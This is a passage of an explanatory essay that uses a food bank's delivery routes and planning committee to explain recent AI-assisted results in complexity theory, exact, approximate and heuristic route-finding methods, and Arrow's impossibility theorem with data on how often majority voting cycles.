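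In October 2026, internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved that there is no such floor. OpenAI announced its proof on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) appeared the next day. Anthropic's model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

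Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2 raised to a constant times *n* × log log *n*/√log *n*, apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*. But it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 for 65,536 decisions, three-quarters for 2<sup>64</sup> and still a half for 2<sup>256</sup>, or about 10<sup>77</sup>.

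In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider uses OpenAI's own settings to calculate how large an input must be before its algorithm does better than trying every combination. The faster of two versions remains an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and conditions, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store an input that large, so the 1985 method is faster in the worst case on any real 3-SAT problem. Practical solvers use another technique, conflict-driven clause learning, which records the cause of each dead end so that the search doesn't repeat it. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning.

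Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The computer scientist William Gasarch points out in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that the main risk is that someone encodes the theorem wrongly, so that Lean checks a proof of something else. Szeider compared OpenAI's formal statement with the intended result and found it correct. Its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's but still refutes ETH. A much shorter proof, 18 pages long, followed within a month. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had the main ideas themselves and used ChatGPT to explore and formalise them.

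### Which lower bounds lost their basis

Many published limits had the form "if ETH is true, no method can do better than this". Fortnow's examples include *clique*, the problem of finding a group in which everyone knows everyone else. His later Computational Complexity post on P versus NP illustrates it with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Trying all groups of *k* people among *n* takes about *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps. ETH implied that no method could do much better, because the exponent would still have to grow in proportion to *k*.

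A stronger version of the hypothesis, SETH, states that the base must approach 2 as the conditions get longer. It implies limits even for problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. One such problem is finding two pantries, out of *n*, that share no opening hour. Comparing every pair takes about *n*² steps, and SETH implies that no method can lower the exponent below 2 if the number of hours grows faster than log *n*. Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk showed that SETH implies a similar limit for computing how many single-letter edits separate two texts.

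SETH implies ETH, so both are false and none of these arguments works any more. Their conclusions may still be true, as Fortnow notes, and some have other support. Researchers often assume the limit on comparing pairs directly, calling it the *orthogonal vectors conjecture*. *More Consequences of Falsifying SETH and the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture* (Abboud, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) supports the conjecture by showing that its failure would mean faster methods for two other problems that had resisted even tiny improvements. This evidence is weaker than a proof, and other results have no comparable support. Fedor Fomin, a co-author of a standard textbook on the subject, told reporters that the refutation would make the book obsolete, according to Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026).

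The refutation does not speed up van routing, for which the best exact method still takes roughly 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps for *n* places in the worst case, because translating the problem into 3-SAT makes it much larger. A simple translation needs a yes-or-no decision for each pairing of a place with a position in the route, so 20 places need 400 decisions. Even a method that took only 2<sup>0.1*m*</sup> steps for *m* decisions would need 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 10<sup>12</sup>, whereas Held–Karp needs 4 × 10<sup>8</sup>.

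### An algebraic relative of P versus NP

A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP and published their proofs within four hours of each other, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). This lower bound depends on no unproved assumption. Anthropic's proof is 73,000 lines of Lean and OpenAI's is 440,000.

The result concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the *determinant* is *ad* − *bc* and the *permanent* is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas add up one product for every way of choosing one number from each row and column, but only the determinant gives some products a minus sign. Suppose the rows are vans, the columns are delivery rounds, and an entry is 1 if the van can do the round and 0 if it can't. The permanent is the number of ways to give each van a different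 round that it can do. For two vans that can each do either of two rounds, the permanent is 2.

The determinant's signs make terms cancel in a way that lets a computer find it quickly. Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that the permanent has no such shortcut. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that VP contains the families of polynomials that a program can compute with polynomially many additions and multiplications, and VNP contains sums of exponentially many values of such polynomials. The permanent is in VNP, and over the real numbers it is in VP only if the two classes are equal.

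Anthropic proved that computing the permanent of an *n* × *n* table takes at least 2 to the power of a constant times (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> additions and multiplications. If that constant were 1, the bound would equal *n* raised to the power (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. This exponent grows slowly, reaching 3 at about 134 million rows and 4 at 2<sup>64</sup> rows, but it grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. For more than 40 years, the highest proven bound had been about *n*² log *n*.

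The proof does not settle P versus NP, because it covers only programs that add and multiply, and ordinary programs can do more. Fortnow illustrates the difference with two similar tasks. One can test whether an algebraic program always outputs zero by feeding it random numbers, since a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is rarely zero at a random point. Testing whether a logical circuit always outputs "false" is as hard as any problem in NP, even for circuits with only two layers.

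### P versus NP in December 2026

Experts disagree about how soon anyone will settle P versus NP. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow wrote that he believed P ≠ NP and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson had written a week earlier that he felt for the first time that a proof was not far off, as Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*.

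Fortnow's reason is that a proof must rule out every efficient program, including every possible neural network, and nobody has a good way to do that. One reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and that ruling out every way of packing spheres once looked just as hopeless, but mathematicians eventually did it. Fortnow's forecast deserves some doubt, because he admits that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years. But his point about missing techniques applies to the latest results too, since neither ETH's refutation nor VP ≠ VNP provides a way to handle general programs.

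The usual reasons for believing that P ≠ NP are also not equally strong. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch lists among them that many attempts to solve problems such as 3-SAT quickly have failed, and that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would make every problem in NP easy. He finds the second more compelling. The first has looked weaker since October, because many people had also failed to find the kind of algorithm that refuted ETH.

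A proof that P ≠ NP would not affect the food bank, because its software was already designed on the assumption that no fast exact method exists. A proof that P = NP might not affect it either, because a method that took *n*<sup>100</sup> steps would be enough for the proof but would need more than 10<sup>130</sup> steps for 20 places.

### Solving the problem exactly

Exact solvers often do far better than the worst case suggests, and have solved problems far too large for Held–Karp. In 2006, a team used a program called Concorde to prove that a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip was the shortest possible. The proof took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines. In 2025, researchers used the same approach to find the shortest walking tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea.

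These solvers use the branch-and-bound idea described for continuous search, but with a lower bound on length instead of an upper bound on score. To get the bound, they let a route use fractions of a road. The fractions at each place must add up to 2, since a van arrives once and leaves once, and the fractions on the roads between any group of places and the rest must add up to at least 2. A computer can solve this relaxed problem quickly. Every real route is also a solution to it, so its answer is never longer than the shortest route. The solver then adds conditions that exclude fractional solutions but no real route, and splits the problem according to whether the van uses a particular road. When the bound reaches the length of the best route found, that route is proved to be the shortest.

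If the food bank stops the solver early, it still has a certified gap between its best route and the bound. An exact solver is therefore a sensible first choice for one van and a few hundred stops, or whenever a small saving will recur many times. Several vans, limited loads and opening hours make the problem much harder, and the solver may stop with a large gap.

### Settling for a guaranteed approximation

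An approximation method runs in polynomial time and guarantees that its result is never worse than a fixed multiple of the best. Nicos Christofides gave the classic one for round trips in 1976. It assumes that driving directly between two places is never longer than going through a third, and it has three steps:

1. Find the shortest set of roads that connects all the places. Removing one leg from the best tour leaves a connected set, so this one is no longer than the best tour.
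2. Some places now have an odd number of these roads. Pair them up so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible, and add a road between each pair. The best tour visits these places in some order, and joining alternate neighbours in that order gives two possible pairings. The shorter pairing is at most half as long as the tour.
3. Every place now has an even number of roads, so the van can drive each road once and return to its start. Skip any place it has already visited, which never lengthens the trip.

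The resulting tour is at most 1.5 times the shortest length. This remained the best guarantee for nearly 50 years, according to *TSP integrality gap via 2-edge-connected multisubgraph problem under coincident IP optima* (2025). Then Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered it by a little more than 10<sup>−36</sup>. For a tour around the world, this lowers the maximum length by far less than the width of a proton, but it was an advance because no one had got below 1.5 before. Many researchers expect that 4/3 is achievable, because they conjecture that the shortest tour is never more than 4/3 of the bound from the relaxed problem.

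The assumption about direct driving is essential. In the translation of Karp's problem, set the distance between unconnected places to 1,000 instead of 2. With 20 places, the shortest tour is either exactly 20 or at least 1,019. A program that always found a tour at most 50 times as long as the shortest could tell these cases apart and so solve an NP-hard problem. The same argument works for any other factor. Road journeys usually meet the assumption if the distances are those of the shortest drives, but one-way streets need other methods.

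Even with the assumption, there are some guarantees that no fast method can give unless P = NP. Researchers prove such limits with *gadgets*, small networks that each represent one condition of a known hard problem, and a better gadget gives a stronger limit. In 2025, researchers at Google found a better gadget with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite and test programs. They used it to prove that guaranteeing a tour less than 111/110 of the shortest length is NP-hard, improving on the previous limit of 117/116. Unless P = NP, then, no fast method can guarantee a tour within 0.9 per cent of the shortest in every case. The best possible guarantee lies somewhere between 0.9 and 50 per cent, but nobody knows where. *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP* (2026), on a related version of the problem, credits GPT-5.6 with helping to choose its gadgets.

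For some other problems, the best known guarantee now matches the proven limit. Suppose certain pairs of foods must not travel together in the van, and the staff want to leave out as few foods as possible. They can repeatedly pick a clashing pair and remove both foods until no clashing pair remains. Any solution must remove at least one food from each of the pairs they picked, and these pairs don't overlap, so the staff remove at most twice as many foods as necessary. An OpenAI model proved in September 2026 that guaranteeing any fixed factor below 2, such as 1.99, is NP-hard. The result appears in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website.

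If the food bank has two vans instead, it may want to separate as many clashing pairs as possible. A method by Michel Goemans and David Williamson guarantees about 87.8 per cent of the maximum, and the model proved that no fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP. It also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this conjecture implies similar limits for a range of optimisation problems.

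A guarantee of this kind is useful when someone must promise a result before seeing the input, or when even a rare terrible route would be unacceptable. But a 50 per cent margin is too loose for choosing among ordinary delivery routes.

### Using a heuristic

A *heuristic* is a method that usually works well but has no useful guarantee. Suppose a food bank at kilometre 0 of a straight road serves pantries 1 and 5 kilometres to the east and 2 and 10 kilometres to the west. A van that always drives to the nearest unvisited pantry goes to 1 east, 2 west, 5 east and 10 west, then home, and travels 1 + 3 + 7 + 15 + 10 = 36 kilometres. The *2-opt* heuristic removes two legs of a route and reconnects the pieces the other possible way, as long as this shortens the trip. Here it can replace the legs of 3 and 15 kilometres with legs of 4 and 8, which gives a route of 30 kilometres, the shortest possible.

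In experiments in the 1990s, David Johnson and Lyle McGeoch compared several methods on random points in a square. The table shows roughly how far each method's tours exceeded a lower bound on the length of the shortest tour.

| Method | Typical excess | Proven worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest unvisited place | 25% | no fixed limit |
| Christofides | 10% | 50% |
| 2-opt | 5% | no fixed limit |
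| 3-opt (exchanges three legs) | 3% | no fixed limit |
| Lin–Kernighan (longer chains of exchanges) | 2% | no fixed limit |

The method with the best guarantee was not the best in practice. A food bank that plans a new route every week should probably prefer Lin–Kernighan, since one poor route does little harm. Real pantries are not located at random, though, so the staff should occasionally compare the heuristic's routes with an exact solver's on a small area. They can also compare the length of a route with a lower bound on the shortest possible length. For a tour of 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, such a bound shows that a route found by a heuristic is within about 0.05 per cent of the shortest. This guarantee applies only to that tour, but it is far tighter than the general guarantee for Christofides' method.

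### Restricting the problem

It may also be possible to switch to an easier problem. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed that for points on a flat map with straight-line distances, polynomial-time methods can get as close to the shortest tour as desired, although the running time rises steeply as the tolerance shrinks. The limit of 111/110 therefore doesn't apply to this case.

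A problem can also be easier to solve when its numbers are small and whole. Suppose a van holds 1,000 kilograms and the staff want to know whether some of 40 parcels fill it exactly. There are about 10<sup>12</sup> possible selections, and this problem, *subset sum*, is NP-hard. But if every parcel weighs a whole number of kilograms, a program can take the parcels one by one and mark which totals are possible so far. This takes 40 × 1,000 = 40,000 steps. If the staff weighed the parcels to the milligram, it would take 40 billion steps, so the method's speed depends on how much rounding the food bank can accept.

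Dividing the work is another common restriction. If 27 pantries are split among three vans in groups of nine, each route has ten places, including the starting point, and the computer needs to check only 544,320 routes in all. But if two neighbouring pantries are in different groups, two vans must drive to the same area, even if each takes the best route for its group. If moving a single pantry to another van sharply shortens the routes, that is a sign that the division was poor.

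### What more capable AI can change

An AI system is a program, so if P ≠ NP, no AI system, however capable, can find the shortest route in polynomial time for every input. A vendor's promise that an AI planner will always find the best route quickly can therefore hold only if P = NP. The limits on approximation also apply to AI systems.

AI can still find better methods where no such limit applies. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a polynomial-time method for a form of scheduling on three identical machines, and a method for subset sum that takes about 2<sup>0.49*n*</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>. With 40 parcels, and ignoring constant factors, that is roughly 790,000 steps instead of 1.05 million, so an improvement that matters to theorists may make little practical difference when loading a van. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's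 model solved under 10 per cent of the problems it received.

AI may help most with the cases people meet in practice. It can write a problem in a form that suits an existing solver, find patterns in a particular town's deliveries, or design a heuristic around those patterns. Fortnow thinks few real-world problems, apart from breaking codes, still need P = NP. That seems too optimistic for large schedules with many constraints, where solvers can still leave a wide gap between the best schedule found and the proven bound. But each improvement narrows the range of problems for which the worst case matters.

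## Combining several people's rankings: Arrow's theorem

Objectives can conflict, and so can the people who choose among the plans. Suppose a committee of Dora, Eli and Fay picks the food bank's weekly plan, and they rank the three plans as follows:

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | A | B | C |
| Eli | B | C | A |
| Fay | C | A | B |

Dora and Fay prefer A to B, Dora and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Fay prefer C to A. These majorities form a *Condorcet cycle*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. No plan is a *Condorcet winner*, which is a plan that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote.

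The committee could vote on two plans and then put the winner against the remaining one. If it starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B against C, the final winner is A, and if it starts with A against C, the final winner is B. Whoever sets the order of the votes therefore chooses the plan.

Majority voting can produce a cycle only when there are three or more alternatives. With two, it has a strong claim to be the right rule. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and ensures that a voter moving towards an alternative breaks a tie in its favour and never takes away its win. If the rule treats voters alike, only the number of votes on each side matters, and if it also treats the alternatives alike, equal numbers must give a tie. One more vote then breaks the tie, and further votes on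 the same side cannot undo the win.

### Arrow's five conditions

Another rule might avoid cycles. Condorcet and several later writers examined particular rules one at a time, whereas Arrow listed the properties a rule should have and asked which rules have them all. In his framework, the people and the alternatives are fixed. Each person's ranking may contain ties, but it must be complete and transitive, so that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. The conditions in their modern form are:

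- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. This excludes rules that work only when opinions happen to fall into a convenient pattern.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties. This excludes majority voting on each pair, because of the committee's cycle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers *x* to *y*, the collective ranking puts *x* above *y*. This excludes a ranking that custom has fixed in advance.
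- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if everyone ranks *x* and *y* the same way in two profiles, the collective ranking of *x* and *y* is the same in both. This excludes the *Borda rule*, which gives points for each place in a ranking and orders the alternatives by total points.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is nobody whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want. This excludes copying Dora's ranking every week.

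The Borda rule violates independence. Suppose that Dora ranks the plans ABC and that Eli and Fay both rank them BAC. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, B gets 5 points and A gets 4. If Dora switches to ACB, A and B tie on 4 points, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

*Arrow's theorem* states that with at least three alternatives and a finite number of people, no rule meets all five conditions. In place of weak Pareto, Arrow's original list in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* required that an alternative never drop in the collective ranking because people rank it higher, and that no collective preference be fixed regardless of what people want. Together with independence, these requirements imply weak Pareto.

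### The proof

The proof assumes that a rule meets the first four conditions and shows that the rule must have a dictator. It follows a version by the economist Amartya Sen, reproduced in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Goldman, 1998). A group is *decisive* for *x* over *y* if the rule puts *x* above *y* whenever everyone in the group does, whatever the others prefer. It is *almost decisive* if the rule puts *x* above *y* when everyone in the group prefers *x* and everyone else prefers *y*.

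If a group is almost decisive for A over B, it is also decisive for every other pair. For A over C, for example, suppose that the group ranks the plans ABC, and everyone else puts B first and ranks A and C in any order. The rule puts A above B, because the group prefers A and everyone else prefers B. It puts B above C, because everyone does. By transitivity, it puts A above C. This holds however the others rank A and C, and by independence nobody's opinion of B can affect that pair, so the group is decisive for A over C.

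The table repeats this argument until it has covered every pair. In each row, people outside the group may rank the two plans in the last column in either order.

| Group ranks | Everyone else puts | Group already prevails on | Everyone agrees on | Group is decisive for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | B first | A over B | B over C | A over C |
| CAB | A last | A over B | C over A | C over B |
| ACB | C first | A over C | C over B | A over B |
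| BAC | A last | A over C | B over A | B over C |
| BCA | C first | B over C | C over A | B over A |
| CBA | B first | C over B | B over A | C over A |

With more than three alternatives, the same steps work on three of them at a time. A group that is almost decisive for one pair is therefore decisive for all pairs.

A decisive group of two or more people also contains a smaller decisive group. To show this, divide it into two parts, H and K, with at least one person in each, and give people the committee's original rankings:

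| People | Ranking |
|---|---|
| H | ABC |
| K | BCA |
| Everyone else | CAB |

Everyone in H and K prefers B to C, so the rule puts B above C. It must also rank A against C. If it puts A above C, H has prevailed against everyone else. By independence, H would prevail whenever people divided over A and C in this way, so H is almost decisive for A over C, and therefore decisive for all pairs.

If the rule does not rank A above C, it ranks C at least as high as A. It also ranks B above C, so by transitivity it ranks B above A. Only K prefers B to A, so K is almost decisive for that pair and therefore decisive for all pairs.

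By weak Pareto, the whole group is decisive. The argument finds a smaller decisive group inside it, then a smaller one inside that, and so on. Because the number of people is finite, this ends with a single decisive person, who is a dictator. With infinitely many people, the process need not end, and Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that the conditions are then compatible. The theorem's proof also works when criteria, rather than people, supply the rankings.

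Majority voting avoids a dictator only because its rankings need not be transitive. Dora and Eli are decisive together, and in the original profile the majority ranks B above C and C above A. Transitivity would require B above A, but Dora and Fay prefer A to B and outvote Eli.

For three people and no ties, one can also check every candidate rule. There are 6<sup>216</sup> ways to assign a strict collective ranking to each of the 216 profiles, a number with 169 digits. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, shows that independence, weak Pareto and a few simple profiles in which cycles must not occur reduce them to eight. The only open question is whether each member wins when standing alone against the other two, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities:

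- In three of the rules, one member always wins and is a dictator.
- If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority voting, which produces a cycle on the committee's original rankings.
- If everybody wins alone, the minority always prevails, and the same rankings produce a cycle in the other direction.
- The other three rules overrule one particular member unless everyone agrees. If that member is Dora and the rankings are ABC, BAC and ACB, the rule puts C above B and B above A. But all three members prefer A to C, so there is a cycle.

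D'Antoni also gives a procedure that finds such a profile for any non-dictatorial rule and any larger number of people.

### What the conditions are for

An unrestricted domain suits a committee that knows nothing yet about its members' preferences. If the committee already knows something about them, its rule need not handle every combination of rankings, but only some restrictions avoid the theorem. Arrow showed that assuming people are selfish is not enough, with an example that can be adapted to a food bank. Two pantries share ten crates of tins and ten of milk. The north pantry can get 5 crates of tins and 1 of milk, 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the south pantry gets the rest. Each pantry cares only about its own deliveries and always wants more of both goods, but no option gives either pantry more of both than another option does. Each pantry could therefore rank the three options in any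 order, so the theorem still applies.

The economist James Buchanan objected that requiring a social ordering means expecting groups to be rational in the way individuals are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow later defended the requirement on other grounds, arguing that transitivity makes the choice independent of the path that leads to it. The committee's votes on successive pairs lack this property. Charles Plott then showed that transitivity of strict preference alone is enough for path independence, so the rule could put B above C while treating A as level with both.

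This weaker requirement blocks part of the proof. In *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, Piggins (2017) points out that a group that is decisive over one pair is still decisive over every pair, but that showing it contains a smaller decisive group needs full transitivity. The gain is small, however, because Allan Gibbard proved that any rule meeting the weaker requirement and the other conditions creates an *oligarchy*, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member can veto any strict collective preference. If the oligarchy is the whole committee, nobody is a dictator, but all three plans tie because Dora, Eli and Fay disagree.

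Sen showed that, with an unrestricted domain, weak Pareto can conflict with giving each person the final say over some private matters. Arrow, by contrast, thought that only someone who wanted to deny people whatever they wished for could dispute weak Pareto.

Non-dictatorship has caused less argument, although a dictator in Arrow's sense need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee that votes by majority, in which one member always adopts a neighbour's opinions. This member is always on the winning side and so counts as a dictator. An unrestricted domain rules out this case because it includes profiles in which the member disagrees with both of the others.

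### The dispute over independence

Independence is the most disputed condition. Arrow defended it with an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have filled in their ballots. Two voters rank the candidates *x*, *y*, *z*, *w*, and a third ranks them *z*, *w*, *x*, *y*. If the four places earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, *x* wins with 10 points to 8 for *z*. If *y* dies and officials remove the name from the ballots, *x* and *z* tie, even though every voter preferred *x* to *y*.

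The example shows a weakness of scoring by points, but it does not quite support the independence condition. Independence concerns changes in people's preferences over a fixed set of candidates, whereas in the example the set of candidates changes and the preferences stay the same.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that the word "irrelevant" is misleading too. In the 2000 United States presidential election, voters' opinions of Abraham Lincoln were irrelevant to comparing George W. Bush with Al Gore, but the independence condition also excludes their opinions of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

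Where voters rank a third alternative may show how strongly they prefer one of the other two. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) gives an example in which 60 per cent of voters rank three alternatives ABC and 40 per cent rank them BCA. A beats each of the others in a majority vote, but B wins under the Borda rule. One argument for B is that the minority puts C between B and A, whereas the majority puts A and B next to each other. This is weak evidence that the minority feels more strongly, though, because it might consider all three almost equally good.

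Ian Little objected in 1952 to comparing profiles. If people's tastes change, he wrote, we have "a new world and a new order", and there is no reason for the new collective ranking to resemble the old one. Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson also wanted to judge social states only by people's actual preferences. Sen, and later Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin, replied that a rule can cover every profile without linking the results for different profiles. On their view, Little's objection applies only to independence, which does link them.

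This seems right for the food bank. The Borda rule produces a group ranking from any set of individual rankings, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a committee used it, a member who moved C in their ranking could change whether the group ranks A above B, even if nobody changed their order of A and B. This matters most if members might misreport their preferences.

In 1976, Robert Parks, and separately Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of the theorem that use only one profile. Instead of independence they assumed *neutrality*, which requires the rule to treat two pairs of alternatives alike if people divide over them in the same way. Samuelson ridiculed this assumption with an example about redistributing chocolate. For the food bank, suppose a crate could be moved from the north pantry to the south pantry, either when the north is full and the south almost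 empty or when the reverse is true. In both cases, people at the south pantry favour the move and people at the north oppose it. Neutrality therefore requires the same verdict on both moves, although the first gives food to people who have almost nothing and the second takes food from people who have almost nothing.

Independence alone does not require this, because it applies to each pair of alternatives separately. But Arrow's conditions together do require it, at least when nobody is indifferent. D'Antoni derives neutrality from independence, weak Pareto and social ordering, a result Julian Blau proved in 1972. Anyone who agrees with Samuelson about the two pantries therefore has a reason to reject one of Arrow's conditions.

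### Is there a will of the people?

In 1982, the political scientist William Riker argued much more broadly that Arrow's theorem makes the idea of a popular will incoherent, so democracy cannot mean government by it. On this view, Dora, Eli and Fay have no collective favourite for a voting rule to discover. Different rules can produce different winners from the same ballots, and when majorities cycle, the outcome may depend on who controls the agenda.

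Some critics reply that a rule can express the popular will without meeting all of Arrow's conditions. Mackie's argument about Nader is an example. If voters' opinions of Nader are relevant, a rule that uses them is not incoherent. Others argue that discussion can give preferences more structure, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites 2013 evidence from Christian List and colleagues that it sometimes does. Nicholas Miller even saw an advantage in cycles, since they can protect minorities from a permanent majority.

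Riker's conclusion also goes further than the theorem. Arrow proved that every non-dictatorial rule breaks one of the other conditions on some profile, but that profile need not be the one voters produce. If 60 per cent of the committee's successors rank the plans ABC and the rest rank them BAC, it is coherent to say that the majority wants A. Riker's argument is strongest where there is a cycle, so it matters how often cycles occur.

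### How often majorities cycle

If all six strict rankings of three plans are equally likely, 12 of the 216 possible profiles for three people are cycles, or 5.6 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches

1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 8.8 per cent.

If the three majority votes were independent coin tosses, 2 of their 8 possible outcomes would be cycles, which gives the 1/4 in the formula. The votes are not independent, because each voter's ranking is transitive. For example, of the three rankings that put A above B, only one also puts B above C. Adding alternatives makes cycles more likely.

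Majority cycles are rare in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella studied 253 elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. Only Peru's 2011 presidential election showed a cycle without a Condorcet winner. After they reweighted that survey to correct for under-represented groups of voters, none of 10,000 samples redrawn from it contained a cycle. Earlier studies had found probable cycles in Denmark's 1994 election and the United States presidential election of 2016.

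This is because political preferences are far from random. Barbaro and Kurella found that people tend to rate a party lower the further it is from them on a left–right scale, which means few voters rank a centrist party last. For three alternatives without ties, Duncan Black's condition for avoiding cycles is that nobody ranks the middle one last. The food bank's plan B is a compromise between A and C, and the committee's cycle depends on Fay ranking B last.

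A cycle can be unlikely even when contests are close. In the survey of the 2017 Dutch election, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 15 respondents, and the VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 8. Reversing both results would create a cycle if D66 still beat GroenLinks. But only about 50 of the 938 respondents held the one strict ranking that favours both reversals, with GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Random changes in the sample were therefore very unlikely to reverse both results.

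Actual ballots give a similar picture for public elections, but not for small online polls. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, looked for Condorcet winners in four collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Number of elections | Without a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 2 (0.4%) |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 14 (1.3%) |
| Australia | 328 | 0 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 5,884 (26.4%) |

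Some of the online polls may lack a winner because of ties, which are common when few people vote. The polls that did have a winner averaged only 33 ballots and 9 options.

Both American cases were cycles. In a 2022 election for the Oakland school board, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. In the other case, a 2021 council election in Minneapolis, one candidate in the cycle beat another by only 15 votes. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) notes that the Minneapolis cycle might have disappeared if voters could have ranked all five candidates.

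Cycles can be much more common outside politics. In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022), a study of many kinds of ranking data, 86 per cent of the elections had a Condorcet winner. Another 8 per cent had an alternative that lost to no other but tied with at least one. In the remaining 6 per cent, every alternative lost to some other, so there must be a cycle. Among the elections that ranked cities, 35 per cent had a cycle of this kind.

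### Why the theorem matters when cycles are rare

A food bank should expect more cycles than a national election, because much of its work is dividing things up. Suppose three pantries vote on how to share a fixed amount of food, and each wants as much as possible for itself. Any proposal gives at least one pantry something. The other two would both gain by splitting that pantry's share between them, so they will outvote it. Every division therefore loses to another, and there is never a Condorcet winner.

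The theorem also covers rules that can fail even when there is no cycle. In the example where voters split 60 to 40, A is the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule chooses B because of where voters rank C. Barbaro and Kurella found that the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner in 93.4 per cent of cases.

Other rules can fail to elect a Condorcet winner in real elections. The ballots in Alaska's 2022 special congressional election showed that Nick Begich would have beaten either opponent head-to-head. But the state used instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes and transfers those ballots to the voters' next choices. Begich had the fewest first-choice votes, so he was eliminated first, and Mary Peltola won.

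Even a committee that expects a Condorcet winner every week must decide in advance what to do when there isn't one. The choice of fallback can change the result. For the Minneapolis cycle, Todd and Volić compared three established methods that always elect a Condorcet winner when there is one. Robin Wonsley Worlobah, who had won the actual election, also won under all three. Yusra Arab won under Todd and Volić's own method, BallotRank, which gives more weight to the size of all the victories and defeats.

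## Choosing a voting rule by the condition to give up

Suppose the food bank's committee now has five members. Three rank the plans ABC and two rank them BCA. This is the same 60-to-40 split for which the Borda rule did not select the Condorcet winner.

| Members | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |

A beats each of the other two plans by 3 votes to 2, and every member prefers B to C. Reasonable voting rules still choose different plans here, because they violate different conditions of Arrow's theorem or require more than a ranking from each member.

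### Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship

Giving up weak Pareto gains almost nothing. Robert Wilson showed in 1972 that if a rule keeps unrestricted domain, social ordering and independence, and fixes no comparison in advance, it must follow a dictator, always tie every alternative, or reverse one person's preferences. Reversing an ABC ranking would put C above B, although all five members prefer B. A rule can instead fix some comparisons in advance, which makes sense if the law requires the food bank to deliver baby food first, but the members then have no say on that point.

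Giving up non-dictatorship has more uses. One person's ranking is always transitive and quick to obtain, so letting one person decide suits matters for which that person is responsible, such as whether the roads are safe to drive. The committee could also draw a member at random each week and adopt that member's favourite. Under this rule, called *random dictatorship*, A is chosen with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Every member has an equal chance of deciding, but the food bank follows B in two weeks out of five, on average, even though a majority prefers A.

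### Independence: the Borda rule

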